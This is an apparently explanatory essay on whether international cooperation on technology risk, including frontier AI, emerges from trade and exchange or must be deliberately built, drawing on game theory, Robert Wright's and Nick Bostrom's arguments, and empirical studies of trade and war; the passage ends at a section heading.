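# Whether international cooperation on technology risk arises by itself or must be deliberately built

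## The question and the concepts it needs

International cooperation on technology risk means states acting together to limit the harm a technology can do across borders. States have needed it for nuclear material, pathogens and ozone-destroying chemicals, and they need it for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Writers disagree about how such cooperation arises. Some think trade and other exchange have expanded human cooperation throughout history and will in time lead states to coordinate on dangerous technologies. Others think states control such risks only through agreements that someone designs, funds and enforces. Two agreements, made about a century apart, show why each view has supporters.

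In the mid-nineteenth century, telegraph lines stopped at national borders. *Paris, 1865* (2015), published by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, describes how a telegram from France to the Grand Duchy of Baden went to a border office in Strasbourg. There a French operator wrote it out and handed it to a colleague from Baden, who translated it and sent it on for retransmission. Each government stood to gain as soon as its lines joined its neighbour's, and in May 1865 twenty states signed a common set of rules.

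Nuclear inspection had a much harder start. In 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada made inspection the condition of access to peaceful nuclear technology, and many of the states to be inspected hated the idea. David Fischer, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), recalled in the IAEA Bulletin (1997) that governments found the thought of unknown foreigners in their most advanced plants "little short of outrageous". The agency's first inspection system, put together in 1961 over Soviet and Indian opposition, covered only research reactors up to a certain size. Inspectors had to give a week's notice and travel by routes the host government chose. According to an account the IAEA published, industrial states without nuclear weapons also feared that inspection might serve as industrial espionage, and they wanted the nuclear powers to open their own civil plants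 in return.

### A scale with two ends

Spontaneous cooperation results from each party pursuing its own interest, without anyone designing rules for the whole group. Deliberately built cooperation depends on rules, bodies or payments that the parties negotiated for that purpose. Most real cases lie between the two.

The idea that order can arise by itself has a long history in economics. *Spontaneous Order* (Sternberg, 2025), a paper from the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London, distinguishes natural orders, such as crystals; artificial orders, such as skyscrapers, which somebody builds for a purpose; and spontaneous orders, which consist of human actions but which nobody constructed. In an earlier version of the definition, on the economics site Econlib, spontaneous orders arise with "no intentional coordination" of their parts. For example, exporters in many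 countries quote prices in dollars because their customers already do, without needing a conference to arrange it.

Governments seldom get that close to the spontaneous end. The telegraph rules belong in the middle, among rules that grow out of practice and are later written down. A union of German states, Austria and the Netherlands adopted Morse equipment for its international lines in 1851, and in 1865 the Paris conference made Morse code the international telegraph alphabet, according to the ITU. Delegates still had to negotiate the treaty. They held sixteen meetings over a French draft, and Russia and Prussia got exceptions from the uniform tariff, according to ITU's *International Telegraph Conference Paris, 1865* (1965).

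A single scale from spontaneous to deliberate hides the difference between negotiated and imposed rules. Young's *Regime dynamics* (1982) describes three ways international rules arise, as spontaneous, negotiated or imposed orders. Imposition is also deliberate, but the weaker party's consent counts for less. The nuclear case had an element of imposition, since the three governments that held the technology made inspection a condition of access to it. The economic order after the Second World War did too. *After Hegemony* (1984), a standard work by the political scientist Robert Keohane, describes its rules as constructed under American leadership. "Deliberately built" therefore covers both bargains among equals and terms that a strong state sets.

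Keohane would not call the most spontaneous cases "cooperation". He calls them harmony, where each actor follows its own interest without regard for the others, and its policies automatically help them reach their goals. The textbook example is the ideal competitive market. For Keohane, cooperation occurs only when policies clash or might clash, and actors adjust them to what others want or are likely to want. They can do this without bargaining, as when one country changes its policy to spare another some damage. If policies clash and nobody tries to adjust them, the result is discord.

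Graefrath and Jahn (2021), in *Conceptualizing interstate cooperation*, consider even this too loose. They imagine two states that each pass strict environmental laws purely to modernise their economies. Each state's laws also spare the other a good deal of pollution, but only by accident. Graefrath and Jahn do not count this as cooperation unless each state at least intends not to obstruct the other's goals. Above this minimum, they distinguish tacit adjustment, explicit coordination and joint action towards a shared goal.

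The definition of cooperation matters because anyone who counts lucky side effects as cooperation will find more of it in the historical record, and probably a steeper rise.

Keohane gives a reason not to put trade at the spontaneous end of the scale and the control of risks at the other. Trade between friendly countries ought to look like harmony, since consumers gain from cheap imports and producers gain from larger markets. In practice, some industries lose when comparative advantage shifts, and they press their governments for protection. That protection pushes costs onto foreigners, and governments then negotiate to contain the dispute. On this account, much of what looks like free exchange already depends on deliberately built rules.

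### Gains, side effects and goods that everyone shares

A positive-sum interaction is one in which all parties can gain at once, as when a country with spare oil trades with a country that has spare grain. The American writer Robert Wright uses the slightly wider term non-zero-sum. *Evolution's Hidden Purpose*, a review of Wright's book *Nonzero* in The Wilson Quarterly, explains that both players in a non-zero-sum game can gain, but both can also lose. An arms race that ends in a ruinous war is therefore also non-zero-sum.

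An externality is a cost or benefit to others that an actor does not count when deciding what to do. A chemical company that empties its waste into a river counts its own expenses but not the fish that die in the country downstream. Keohane's state of harmony has no harmful externalities, which is one reason he calls it idealised and unreal.

A public good benefits everyone, whether or not they helped to provide it. The eradication of smallpox, for example, protects countries that paid nothing towards it. Public goods can be hard to fund even when their total benefits exceed their cost. Suppose that each of ten states can spend 10 on a shared warning system, and that every such payment is worth 3 to each of the ten. One payment then creates benefits of 30 at a cost of 10, but the state that makes it gets only 3 back. A government that considers only its own return will keep its money and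 hope that the other nine pay.

An international institution is a lasting set of rules among states, whether or not an organisation runs it. The telegraph convention was an institution from 1865, although it had no permanent bureau until 1868. Many scholars use the term "regime" instead, meaning the principles, norms, rules and procedures on which expectations converge in one area of international relations. Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger (1997) note in *Theories of international regimes* that most students of regimes treat them as a special case of institutions.

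### What two games predict

Game theory gives a compact way to state when self-interest suffices. In the prisoner's dilemma two players choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or to defect. The name comes from a story about two suspects who must each decide whether to inform on the other, but the players might as well be two states that have promised to give up a weapon. Four payoffs define the game: T, the temptation to defect while the other cooperates; R, the reward for joint cooperation; P, the penalty for joint defection; and S, the "sucker's payoff" for cooperating alone. With the conventional values T=5, R=3, P=1 and S=0, the table looks like this, with the row player's payoff first in each cell:

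| Prisoner's dilemma | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, a player scores 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other defects, a player scores 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is better in both cases, so the prediction for a single encounter is that both defect and score 1 each, although both could have scored 3. Trust does not help, because a player who is certain the other will cooperate gains even more by defecting.

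In a teaching text of the Cultural Evolution Society, a player who cooperates loses c and gives the other player b, where b is larger than c. If both cooperate, each gains b − c, a positive amount, so the game is positive-sum. But each player gains c by defecting instead, whatever the other does. So proving that all states would gain from restraint does not prove that they will show it. The ten states with their warning system face the same problem in a larger group, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* accordingly discusses public goods together with the dilemma for multiple players.

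The stag hunt differs from this in one respect. Two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch hares alone. Swapping the two highest payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, so that R=5 and T=3, is enough to produce it:

| Stag hunt | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In this game, the best choice depends on what the other hunter does. A hunter who expects company prefers the stag, with 5 against 3, and a hunter who expects to be alone prefers the hare, with 1 against 0. A single encounter therefore has two stable outcomes. Both hunt stag, which is better for both, or both hunt hare, and which one occurs depends on what they expect of each other. If p is the probability that the other hunts stag, hunting stag yields 5p on average and hunting hare yields 1 + 2p, so stag is the better choice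 when p exceeds one third. The threshold rises if hunting stag alone brings a loss. If the lone stag hunter lost 6 instead of getting nothing, p would have to exceed seven ninths, or about 78 percent. A state that disarms alone may well face a loss of that kind.

An agreement to hunt the stag is self-enforcing, because each party prefers to keep it if the others will, even without a higher authority. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, an agreement to cooperate gives neither party a reason to do so unless something changes the payoffs, such as a penalty for cheating or a payment for compliance. Such measures usually need verification, the means by which parties find out whether the others are keeping an agreement. Keohane's harmony can be modelled by swapping the two lowest payoffs of the stag hunt, so that cooperating alone yields 1 and joint defection yields 0. Cooperation is then the better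 choice whatever the other player does.

The telegraph resembled a stag hunt. A government gained little from common equipment if its neighbours used something else, but once they had adopted it, no government had much reason to leave. Inspection looks more like a prisoner's dilemma for any state that wants to inspect its rivals' plants and keep its own closed. But a state that wants a bomb only because it fears its neighbour's bomb is in a stag hunt. Which game states are playing therefore depends on what their governments want, and people can misjudge that. The predictions of both games also apply only to a single encounter, and repeated dealings can change them.

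### Three questions in place of one

Whether cooperation on technology risk will arise by itself is three separate questions, and evidence on one of them does little to answer the others.

The first question is whether cooperation among states is increasing over time. Wright thinks it is, and expects cultural evolution to lead eventually to cooperation on a planetary scale. The philosopher Nick Bostrom agrees about the direction. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), he judges it more likely than not that the world will end up with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Realists, who explain world politics by power, expect no such trend, because no government stands above the states and each state must watch its relative gains (how much it gains compared with its rival).

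The second question is whether such a trend, if it exists, would extend from exchange to the control of risks. Institutionalists argue that this depends on design. Shared interests make cooperation possible, and well-made rules help even selfish governments achieve it. Keohane (1982) begins *The demand for international regimes* by observing that such rules exist in many areas where realist theory gives little reason to expect them. In his later book he adds that they are easier to maintain than to create.

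The third question is whether cooperation would address the risk before the harm occurs. The answer can be no even if the answers to the first two questions are yes. Bostrom himself points out that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars, and he suggests that a war fought with weapons of mass destruction could speed up the next step. A late agreement may still be worth a great deal if the harm leaves survivors and time to learn, but otherwise it comes too late.

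Someone can be confident in the trend and still think it unlikely to avert the danger. A person who is 90 percent sure of the trend, gives even odds that it would extend to dangerous technologies, and gives even odds that, if it does, it would do so in time should put the chance that it will avert the danger at a little over one in five.

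## The argument that exchange makes cooperation grow

The belief that trade draws states together is much older than Wright. Montesquieu, a French judge and political philosopher, wrote in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748) that peace is the natural effect of trade. He reasoned that two nations that trade come to depend on each other, since one has an interest in buying and the other in selling.

Immanuel Kant gave trade a smaller role in bringing peace. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), he wrote that the spirit of commerce could not coexist with war and would sooner or later take hold of every people. But he also called for republican constitutions and a federation of free states, which trade does not create.

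The British journalist Norman Angell made the economic case in *The Great Illusion* (1910). He argued that a modern nation could not enrich its people by conquest, though many people remember him for announcing, four years before the First World War, that war had become impossible. The wealth of an industrial country consists largely of credit, contracts and working businesses. A conqueror who confiscated it would destroy much of its value and ruin those of his own banks and merchants who had dealings there. If the conqueror left property alone, the inhabitants would still own it and his own citizens would be no richer. Angell concluded that war was futile, but he did not think this was enough to prevent it. Governments might well fight as long as they believed they would gain, and he wrote the book to change their minds.

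### From better tools to wider government

Wright's *Nonzero* (2000) applies the idea to the whole of history. In the book's introduction, *The Storm Before the Calm*, Wright (2001) says that new technologies make richer kinds of non-zero-sum interaction possible, and that social structures then evolve that turn the possibility into actual gains. He thinks this pattern has repeated for at least 15,000 years.

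The argument can be split into four steps. First, a technology makes it easier to communicate, move goods or work together. A 2001 review of Robert Wright's *Nonzero* from the free-market Foundation for Economic Education lists writing, money and printing among his examples.

Second, people can now gain from dealings that used to be impossible or not worth the trouble. In a talk that the think tank Carnegie summarised, Wright gave the example of the Shoshone, a Native American people who hunted rabbits with large nets. Using the nets required a division of labour, so the new tool led them to organise.

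Third, societies that take up such opportunities outgrow those that do not. Wright writes in *Nonzero*, "To stay strong, a society must adopt new technologies." A society that refuses new technologies loses ground to its neighbours or ends up copying them.

Fourth, governance expands to the scale of the exchange. Traders want protection from thieves, for instance, and if no state provides it they may organise it themselves. In the lecture *Technology and Interdependence*, Wright (2003) mentioned the Hanseatic League, an association of north German trading towns that fought off pirates. A review of the book, *The Long View*, presents this step as one of Wright's laws of history. Exchange now spans the planet while governments remain national or regional, so governance has yet to reach the same scale.

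Wright accepts that in such dealings the powerful sometimes exploit the weak and that some games leave everyone worse off, but he claims that gains outweigh losses over the long run. Since a shared loss also makes a game non-zero-sum, he can extend the pattern from trade to epidemics, terrorism and global warming.

The fourth step is the least secure. FEE points out that governments may grow because exchange has produced a surplus worth seizing, a possibility Wright raises but does not resolve. In that case, government would still expand after trade did, as Wright expects, but its expansion would not show that people were cooperating more.

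The book's subtitle is *The Logic of Human Destiny*, but by "destiny" Wright means an outcome whose chances are "very, very high", not one that is "literally inevitable". He compares humanity to a poppy seed, which is likely to become a poppy, although some seeds are eaten on bagels. Judging by history, he expects the present turbulence to give way to a calmer order with global political structures, but he also warns that "we could blow up the world".

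### Extending the line

Bostrom starts from a similar series: hunter-gatherer bands, chiefdoms, city-states, nation states, and now regional alliances and international bodies. He extends the series to a single top-level agency, which he expects to emerge and calls a singleton. A singleton can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy and effectively control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory.

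A singleton could be a dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a sufficiently powerful machine, or a moral code that everyone followed and enforced. Any of these could solve global coordination problems, including arms races. Bostrom does not assume that the result would be good. When one state ruins itself, others can overtake it or take in its emigrants, but a world under a bad singleton would have no outsiders to do either.

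Bostrom's series is less regular than it looks, because its latest entries cover more territory than the earlier ones but have much less authority over it. When a chiefdom absorbed a band, the band lost much of its power to act independently. States that join international bodies keep their armies and usually their right to leave. A singleton would need both the territory and the authority.

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Guive Assadi also observes that no single state has ever ruled the whole world, so all of history is a history of competing entities. This observation and the trend toward greater cooperation are both accurate, but they suggest opposite forecasts. Bostrom and Assadi both cite *Nonzero* for the trend, so their agreement adds little evidence for it.

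### Conquest also made societies larger

Societies grew larger in large part through war. The American anthropologist Robert Carneiro proposed in 1970 that the first states arose where farmers had nowhere to flee. In the coastal valleys of Peru, between desert, mountains and sea, a defeated village had to stay and submit. In the Amazon basin, where land was plentiful, the losers could move away, so villages stayed independent.

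The sociologist Charles Tilly gave a related account of Europe, which by his count had about five hundred more or less independent political units in 1500 and about twenty-five in 1900. In his account, rulers who wanted armies built administrations to collect the taxes that paid for them, and the rulers who did this well took over their neighbours.

Peter Turchin, who models history mathematically, has generalised the point with Sergey Gavrilets. *Evolution of Complex Hierarchical Societies* explains large hierarchical societies as a response to selection by warfare. It tests this idea on a database of the largest territorial states, mostly pre-industrial. In *Growth*, the historian Ian Morris finds that the area under agricultural states grew massively between 1000 BCE and 1350 CE, mostly at the expense of farming villages.

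Wright accepts much of this. In the talk that Carnegie summarised, he said that zero-sum conflict between societies had encouraged cooperation within them, because a common enemy unites people. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama, who reviewed *Nonzero* in The Wilson Quarterly, reads the book's anthropology as support for Kant's idea of "asocial sociability", that people often cooperate because they have to compete with or fight other groups.

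But war's role weakens the inference in two ways. First, the size of a society becomes a poor measure of cooperation, since a village that pays tribute after a defeat belongs to a larger society but may have gained nothing from it. Second, the mechanism stops working at the last step, because a world community has no outside rival. Wright replaces the common enemy with a common threat, such as a pandemic. A threat can give people a reason to unite, but in Turchin's model war spread cooperation because groups that held together replaced competing groups that did not. This cannot happen at the scale of the whole planet, where there is only one group. People would have to see the danger and act on it, which puts the last step near the deliberate end of the scale.

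### One history and no deadline

Even if exchange was the main cause of past growth, there is only one human history to generalise from, as Andrew Berry pointed out in the London Review of Books. He also offered a more mundane explanation of the trend. Societies started out about as simple as they could be, so any change was bound to make some of them more complex, even if nothing favoured complexity.

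Wright answers that the continents served as separate trials. Cities arose independently in the Middle East, China and Central America, and people invented agriculture several times in places far apart. This is his best evidence against the view that history could just as easily have taken any other course. Berry finds it interesting but doubts that it identifies the cause. City dwellers must cooperate, but that does not show that cities arose from an impulse to cooperate. The comparison also cannot show how likely states are to unite, because several continents produced states but there is only one world in which to observe whether states unite.

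The theory's lack of a timetable is a bigger problem. Fukuyama agrees that history has a direction over thousands of years, but over a decade or a generation, the scales that matter to people alive now, he thinks societies can get stuck. He mentions economists who hold that China was stuck in a poor equilibrium for most of a thousand years. If the theory allows for a pause that long, no setback within a lifetime could count as evidence against it.

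Saying that worldwide political union will come "eventually" can mislead, because it may still be unlikely soon and a catastrophe could come first. Suppose the chance of lasting union is 2 percent in any given century. Over a hundred centuries the chance rises to about 87 percent, but for the coming century it is still 2 percent. If each century also carries a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe that ends the process for good, union is twice as likely as catastrophe in every century, so the chance that it comes first is two in three. For that chance to reach 95 percent, union would have to be nineteen times as likely as catastrophe.

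Put this way, Wright's "very, very high" becomes a claim about two rates, and evidence can count against it. A century of frequent nuclear crises and weakening international bodies would make it less credible. So would a long expansion of trade not followed by wider governance, or the discovery of a densely settled region that kept acquiring better tools for millennia without forming anything larger than villages. In Wright's own wording, though, very little could refute the forecast, because more integration confirms it, less integration counts as a delay, and annihilation is like a poppy seed that ends up on a bagel instead of growing into a poppy.

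The trend also leaves open what kind of order it will lead to. Pierre Lemieux, in a hostile review for the Independent Institute, starts from the same information revolution and speculates that it will let people supply public goods through private cooperation until the state withers away.

### The condition in *The God Test*

Wright later applied the argument to AI in *The God Test*, published in June 2026. Some of the dangers he has in mind, such as an engineered virus or an AI system that attacks computer networks, can start in one country and do damage in another, so no government can protect its people by national policy alone. In *The future arrived this week*, published in April, Wright (2026) wrote that nations would have to form a "true global community" to deal with this. He is only moderately impressed by existing treaties, because few are global, many lack enforcement, and they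 tend to weaken over time.

Wright states the link to his older thesis most plainly in *The God Test*, a conversation with the law professor Jack Goldsmith that shares the book's title. He says the logic of technological evolution will push the world towards more international governance "if we respond rationally". He also thinks people will need a modest moral improvement, above all in seeing how things look to an adversary. He says of this improvement, "I'm not predicting it, but it's possible."

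*The Storm Before the Calm* already speaks of a test of political and moral imagination, and the closing pages of *Nonzero* suggest that the outcome may depend on the spread of moral knowledge. In that sense, *The God Test* spells out a condition that the earlier book assumed. But Wright is less confident than he was in 2000, when he treated success as the likely course and ruin as the exception. He now says what would have to happen but declines to predict that it will, which is a substantial retreat for anyone who relied on *Nonzero* as a prediction.

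Two sides that respond rationally to their own incentives can also fail to cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma, both defect and both do badly. Alan Rozenshtein, another law professor, presses Wright on this on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein and Wright, 2026). He says even hawks would welcome cooperation with China, so the question is whether institutions exist that make it possible in game-theoretic terms. Wright answers that he prefers the phrase "global governance" to "world government" because the latter suggests more centralisation. He wants governance to stay as decentralised as possible, since a totalitarian world order would have no competitors. He then turns to the biases that keep rivals from understanding each other.

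One of these is the attribution error, in which people put an enemy's bad acts down to character and dismiss the good ones as a pose. Correcting this bias would help in a stag hunt, where a state holds back because it underestimates the chance that the other will cooperate. It would do little in a prisoner's dilemma, where a rival has reason to cheat however well it is understood. Wright's remedy therefore fits only some of the risks he lists, and the others require a change in the payoffs.

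Goldsmith doubts that the remedy can arrive in time. He considers the biological weapons treaty a failure, even though he thinks it was one of the easier cases, and he notes that this kind of cooperation takes decades. He is not reassured by the West's Cold War alliance either, because the United States largely paid for it and protected its members. Reading the book made him more pessimistic. Wright replies that the biological weapons treaty has no enforcement mechanism even on paper, and that opinion can change quickly. He points out that talks with China and voluntary reviews of new models in the United States followed the announcement of Mythos, an AI model with unusual hacking abilities, without any disaster. He hopes a near miss will be enough to prompt cooperation, but fears it may take a catastrophe.

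Other reviewers cite history. George Scialabba (2026) agrees that the case for international governance of AI is obvious, but adds that the case for nuclear disarmament was just as obvious sixty years ago, as was the case for strict control of greenhouse gases thirty years ago. The reviewer for The New Republic writes that eighty years of nuclear danger have made people neither wiser nor more cooperative. This is overstated, because the same danger led states to accept inspectors they had at first resented. Scialabba's narrower point, that people can recognise a common danger for decades and still leave most of it in place, is harder to answer.

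### Competition without anyone choosing

Some writers accept that history has a direction but deny that anyone chose it. Assadi's main example is farming. Farmers got more food from a given area than hunter-gatherers, so they could support larger populations, and they tended to win when the two groups fought over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and more diseased than the people they displaced. Assadi thinks most people would probably have voted against farming if they had been able to vote on it.

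Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, describes the same mechanism in the interview *Allan Dafoe on why technology is unstoppable*. In his account, technology creates new options, and military and economic competition pushes societies to take them. Japan had deliberately limited its technology for centuries when an American squadron of steam-powered warships arrived in 1853 and forced it to open to trade. Within fifteen years Japan had begun to remake itself to catch up. The episode fits Wright's third step, but the exchange began under threat of force.

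Wright argues that competition favours societies that trade and organise on a larger scale. But the same competition puts a society at a disadvantage if it gives up a useful but dangerous technology that its rivals keep. Competition could therefore bring more trade and larger states while making restraint harder.

Neither writer thinks the pressure is irresistible. Dafoe believes people can influence how a technology develops, who develops it and what they use it for first. Assadi observes that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although he thinks this hurts their economies. He suggests that modern societies can make such choices partly because they are rich and partly because technology changes too fast for competition to eliminate every costly practice, but either condition could end.

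Assadi thinks three things could keep competition from determining the future: a world government, strong coordination among many states, or defensive technology so good that communities can ignore their rivals. If nothing else could, the chance of a future that almost nobody would have chosen is at least the chance that none of the three appears. Someone who gives each of them a 50% chance, assuming the others have failed, should put the chance of that future at one in eight or more.

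## Whether trade prevents war

Researchers have tested Montesquieu's claim that trade leads to peace better than any other step in the argument from exchange. Economists have trade figures going back two centuries, and political scientists have listed the wars and smaller clashes of the same period. Most of the better recent studies find that two states are less likely to fight when they trade more with each other. How much less likely is far from settled, and the First World War broke out among close trading partners.

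### What a government stands to lose

The simplest way trade could prevent war is by making it more costly. War interrupts trade, so a government whose country trades more with a rival has more to lose by attacking it. *Trade policy in the shadow of war* (Thoenig, 2024) cites estimates by the economists Reuven Glick and Alan Taylor for 1870 to 1997. Trade between countries at war fell by 85 percent and their trade with neutral countries by 12 percent, and both took about ten years to recover. Glick and Taylor put the cost of the Second World War to the average belligerent at the equivalent of a permanent loss of 6.6 percent of its annual GDP. Lost trade came to 2.5 percent, which Thoenig estimates raised the cost of the war by roughly a third.

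Trade can also make threats more believable. Any government can say it will fight over an island, but one that breaks off talks with a major trading partner and sees its own stock market fall shows that it will accept a real loss, without moving any troops. The political scientist Erik Gartzke and two colleagues argued in 2001 that financial markets help keep the peace in this way. In their view, the prospect of lost trade is not enough for a government to judge what its rival is willing to fight for. Schneider (2010), in *Economics and Conflict*, objects that such models do not treat firms and investors as actors with their own plans.

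Those firms are the third channel, because commerce gives them a stake in good relations. The heads of Tesla, Apple, Boeing and Nvidia went with Donald Trump to Beijing in May 2026, and Wei (2026), in *The World Economy After the Trump-Xi Summit*, notes that their businesses rely on good relations with China. But producers who compete with imports may gain when a conflict shuts out foreign rivals. Schneider argued in earlier work with Günther Schulze that even exporters put up with small military adventures as long as the gains from open markets outweigh the costs.

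Schneider also finds the simplest version of the cost argument circular. If war never pays and governments are rational, no government ever chooses war, so the argument assumes the peace it is supposed to explain. A useful account has to explain first why states fight even though war is costly, and then what trade changes.

### Why states fight over what they could divide

The American political scientist James Fearon gave the standard account in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys things, so two states that could foresee its outcome would both do better to agree on that outcome without fighting. Suppose A and B dispute a territory worth 100. A would have a 60 percent chance of winning a war, and fighting would do 10 worth of damage to each side. The right-hand column adds trade that is worth 5 to each side and that a war would destroy.

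| | No trade at stake | Trade worth 5 to each at stake |
|---|---|---|
| **What A expects from war** | 60 − 10 = 50 | 60 − 10 − 5 = 45 |
| **What B expects from war** | 40 − 10 = 30 | 40 − 10 − 5 = 25 |
| **Shares for A that suit both better than war** | between 50 and 70 | between 45 and 75 |

The range of acceptable settlements is as wide as the two sides' costs of war added together. Trade widens it from 20 to 30.

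But both columns contain a range, so something else must explain why wars happen. One of Fearon's explanations is that governments know things their rivals do not, and have reason to bluff. Suppose B may be stronger than it looks, and A would win only 40 percent of the time if it is. With no trade at stake, a strong B will fight unless it gets 50, while a weak B will settle for 30. A can make only one demand. If it asks for 50, B accepts either way. If it asks for 70, a weak B accepts and a strong B fights, which leaves A with 30 on average. Asking for 70 therefore gives A a better average result than asking for 50 if A is more than 50 percent sure that B is weak.

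With the trade at stake, the cautious demand becomes 55, the greedy one becomes 75, and a war with a strong B leaves A with 25. The greedy demand is now the better choice only if A is more than 60 percent sure that B is weak. Trade has made A more careful, but an overconfident government will still make the greedy demand and risk war.

A commitment problem can cause war even when neither side is bluffing. Suppose B is growing stronger, so that A has a 60 percent chance of winning a war today but will have only a 30 percent chance in ten years. Control of the territory is worth 100 over those ten years and another 300 after that. By fighting now, A would lose 10 in the war itself and 20 in trade, so it expects 0.6 × 400 − 30 = 210 from war.

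If A waits, B can immediately hand over at most 100, the entire value of the first ten years. After that, B only has to offer what A could get by fighting, which is at most 30 percent of 300, or 90. Waiting is therefore worth at most 190 to A, so A attacks. B would be willing to promise A 40 percent of the later value, which would raise A's total to 220 and leave both sides better off than a war, but nobody can hold B to that promise once B is strong.

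Trade can prevent this kind of war too, if it is large enough compared with the shift in power. In this example, A would no longer gain by attacking if war destroyed trade worth more than 40 to A. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2025), in *Interstate Conflict and International Trade*, add that states without a common authority also cannot commit to staying unarmed, so even a successful settlement usually leaves both sides paying for weapons.

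### Two measures of dependence and opposite answers

For years the best-known studies contradicted each other. John Oneal and Bruce Russett, in *The Classical Liberals Were Right* (1997), studied pairs of states between 1950 and 1985 that were neighbours or included a great power. They measured each state's dependence as its trade with the other divided by its GDP, and used the lower of the two figures. Pairs with a higher figure had fewer militarised disputes. Katherine Barbieri, in *Economic Interdependence* (1996), studied the years 1870 to 1938 and measured the share of each state's total trade that went to the other. She found that extensive ties made disputes more likely.

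The two measures can rank the same country very differently. A poor country with a GDP of 100 might trade only 5 abroad, of which 4 is with one neighbour. It depends heavily on that neighbour by Barbieri's measure, because the neighbour accounts for 80 percent of its trade, but very little by Oneal and Russett's, because that trade is only 4 percent of its GDP. Barbieri's period also includes the First World War and the years leading up to the Second.

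Most of these studies use the Correlates of War data, in which a militarised dispute can be anything from a threat of force to a war with at least 1,000 military deaths. Researchers use this broad category because states have fought fewer than 150 wars with each other since 1815, too few for most statistical purposes. A finding of fewer disputes may therefore mostly reflect fewer naval stand-offs and border incidents, rather than fewer wars.

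Thoenig sees a deeper flaw in most of the early work, which pooled all pairs of states and compared them with one another. Neighbours trade more than distant countries and also have more to quarrel about, which makes trade look like a cause of war. Trade can also look like a cause of peace, because friendly states trade more and fight less. Later researchers have mostly compared each pair with itself over time, so that lasting features such as a common border don't affect the comparison.

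### Trade with a rival and trade with everyone else

Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2008), in *Make Trade Not War?*, argue that a country's openness to the rest of the world could counteract the effect of its trade with a rival. A state that buys most of its grain from its rival would lose that supply in a war, but the loss would matter much less if it could buy from twenty other countries. In their data on conflicts between 1950 and 2000, trade between two states lowered the risk of conflict between them, while their openness to everyone else raised it. They describe the effect on neighbouring countries as surprisingly large.

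If they are right, more globalisation need not bring more peace. This would fit the long-run figures, in which world trade and conflict have no steady relation. Thoenig notes that both were high in the late nineteenth century and fell between the world wars, but that after 1945 trade rose while conflict declined.

Thoenig also uses a version of this model to estimate that a full-scale war with Russia would have cost Ukraine about 18 percent of its consumption in the mid-1990s but less than 9 percent in 2018, because Ukraine had shifted its purchases away from Russia. The calculated chance of settling a dispute peacefully stayed at 100 percent until 2014 and had fallen to 94 percent by 2018, four years before Russia's full-scale invasion. Thoenig presents these figures as an illustration. He sets leaders' non-economic reasons for war or peace to zero, although they were most of what mattered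 in this case.

The 2008 result has not replicated well. Ito (2025), in *Trade and War, Revisited*, used data for 1976 to 2014 and found both expected effects when he compared disputes with trade in the same year. But a dispute can also depress trade in that year, so cause and effect are hardest to separate in this comparison. When he used trade from four years earlier, as Martin and his colleagues had, neither effect was statistically significant. He also reran their attempt to isolate the part of trade that politics does not influence. One of its variables, which counts tariff preferences, should only take the values 0, 1 or 2, but the published code produced values such as 5 and 8. After he corrected this, the results disappeared. The later period may explain some of the difference. Still, the claim that openness to third countries makes war more likely now has weaker support than the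 claim that trade between rivals makes it less likely.

### Trade among allies

Jackson and Nei (2015), in *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade*, model whole networks of states. Alliances take resources to maintain, so a country drops any ally it does not need for its defence. This leaves so few alliances that some group of states can always join forces to attack another, perhaps one of its own allies. They prove that without trade no network of alliances is both peaceful and stable. If allies also trade, they have a reason to keep alliances that they do not need militarily. The network becomes denser, and attacking an ally means losing a trading partner.

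The historical pattern fits. Between 1816 and 1950, a country had 2.5 alliances on average, and an alliance had about a 70 percent chance of lasting another five years. After 1950, the average rose to 10.5 alliances and the chance to 95 percent. The yearly number of wars per pair of countries fell by more than 90 percent, from 0.00056 in 1820–1959 to 0.00005 in 1960–2000.

This last figure overstates the support for the theory. The number of states rose from 23 in 1816 to 192 in 2003, and the number of pairs grew much faster, adding combinations such as Fiji and Paraguay that were never likely to fight. Wars per country fell by about two thirds, which is still a large drop. But nuclear weapons arrived at about the same time as the trade boom. Jackson and Nei reply that in their model nuclear weapons without trade cannot produce the dense, lasting alliances of the past seventy years. This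 supports trade as the cause of the alliances but doesn't settle how much of the peace came from nuclear weapons.

### Pairs of democracies

Ito's own analysis follows each pair of countries over time and allows for anything that affects one country in a given year, such as a revolution or a recession. He finds that trade goes with fewer disputes mainly when both countries are democracies. By his coefficient, doubling the trade between two democracies lowers the yearly chance of a dispute by about 0.03 percentage points. (Ito gives 0.05, because he treats a doubling as a full unit on the logarithmic scale.) Disputes are rare, occurring in 1,178 of his 267,344 observations, or 0.44 percent, so the reduction is roughly 8 percent of the average risk. If democracies have fewer disputes with each other than average, the proportional effect on them is larger.

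For a democracy paired with an authoritarian state, the coefficient is only about a quarter as large. For two authoritarian states, Ito finds no effect distinguishable from zero. He attributes this to elections, which let voters and firms punish a government that ruins a profitable relationship. A one-party state has less to fear from them. If he is right, trade should do least to restrain the rivalries of greatest concern, including the one between the United States and China.

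Ito cannot fully rule out that two democracies became friendlier for some other reason, and that this led them to trade more and quarrel less. He finds that the previous year's trade also goes with fewer disputes, which is slight evidence against this explanation. But friendly relations last longer than a year, so they could have increased trade in one year and reduced disputes in the next.

### What happened when air freight became cheap

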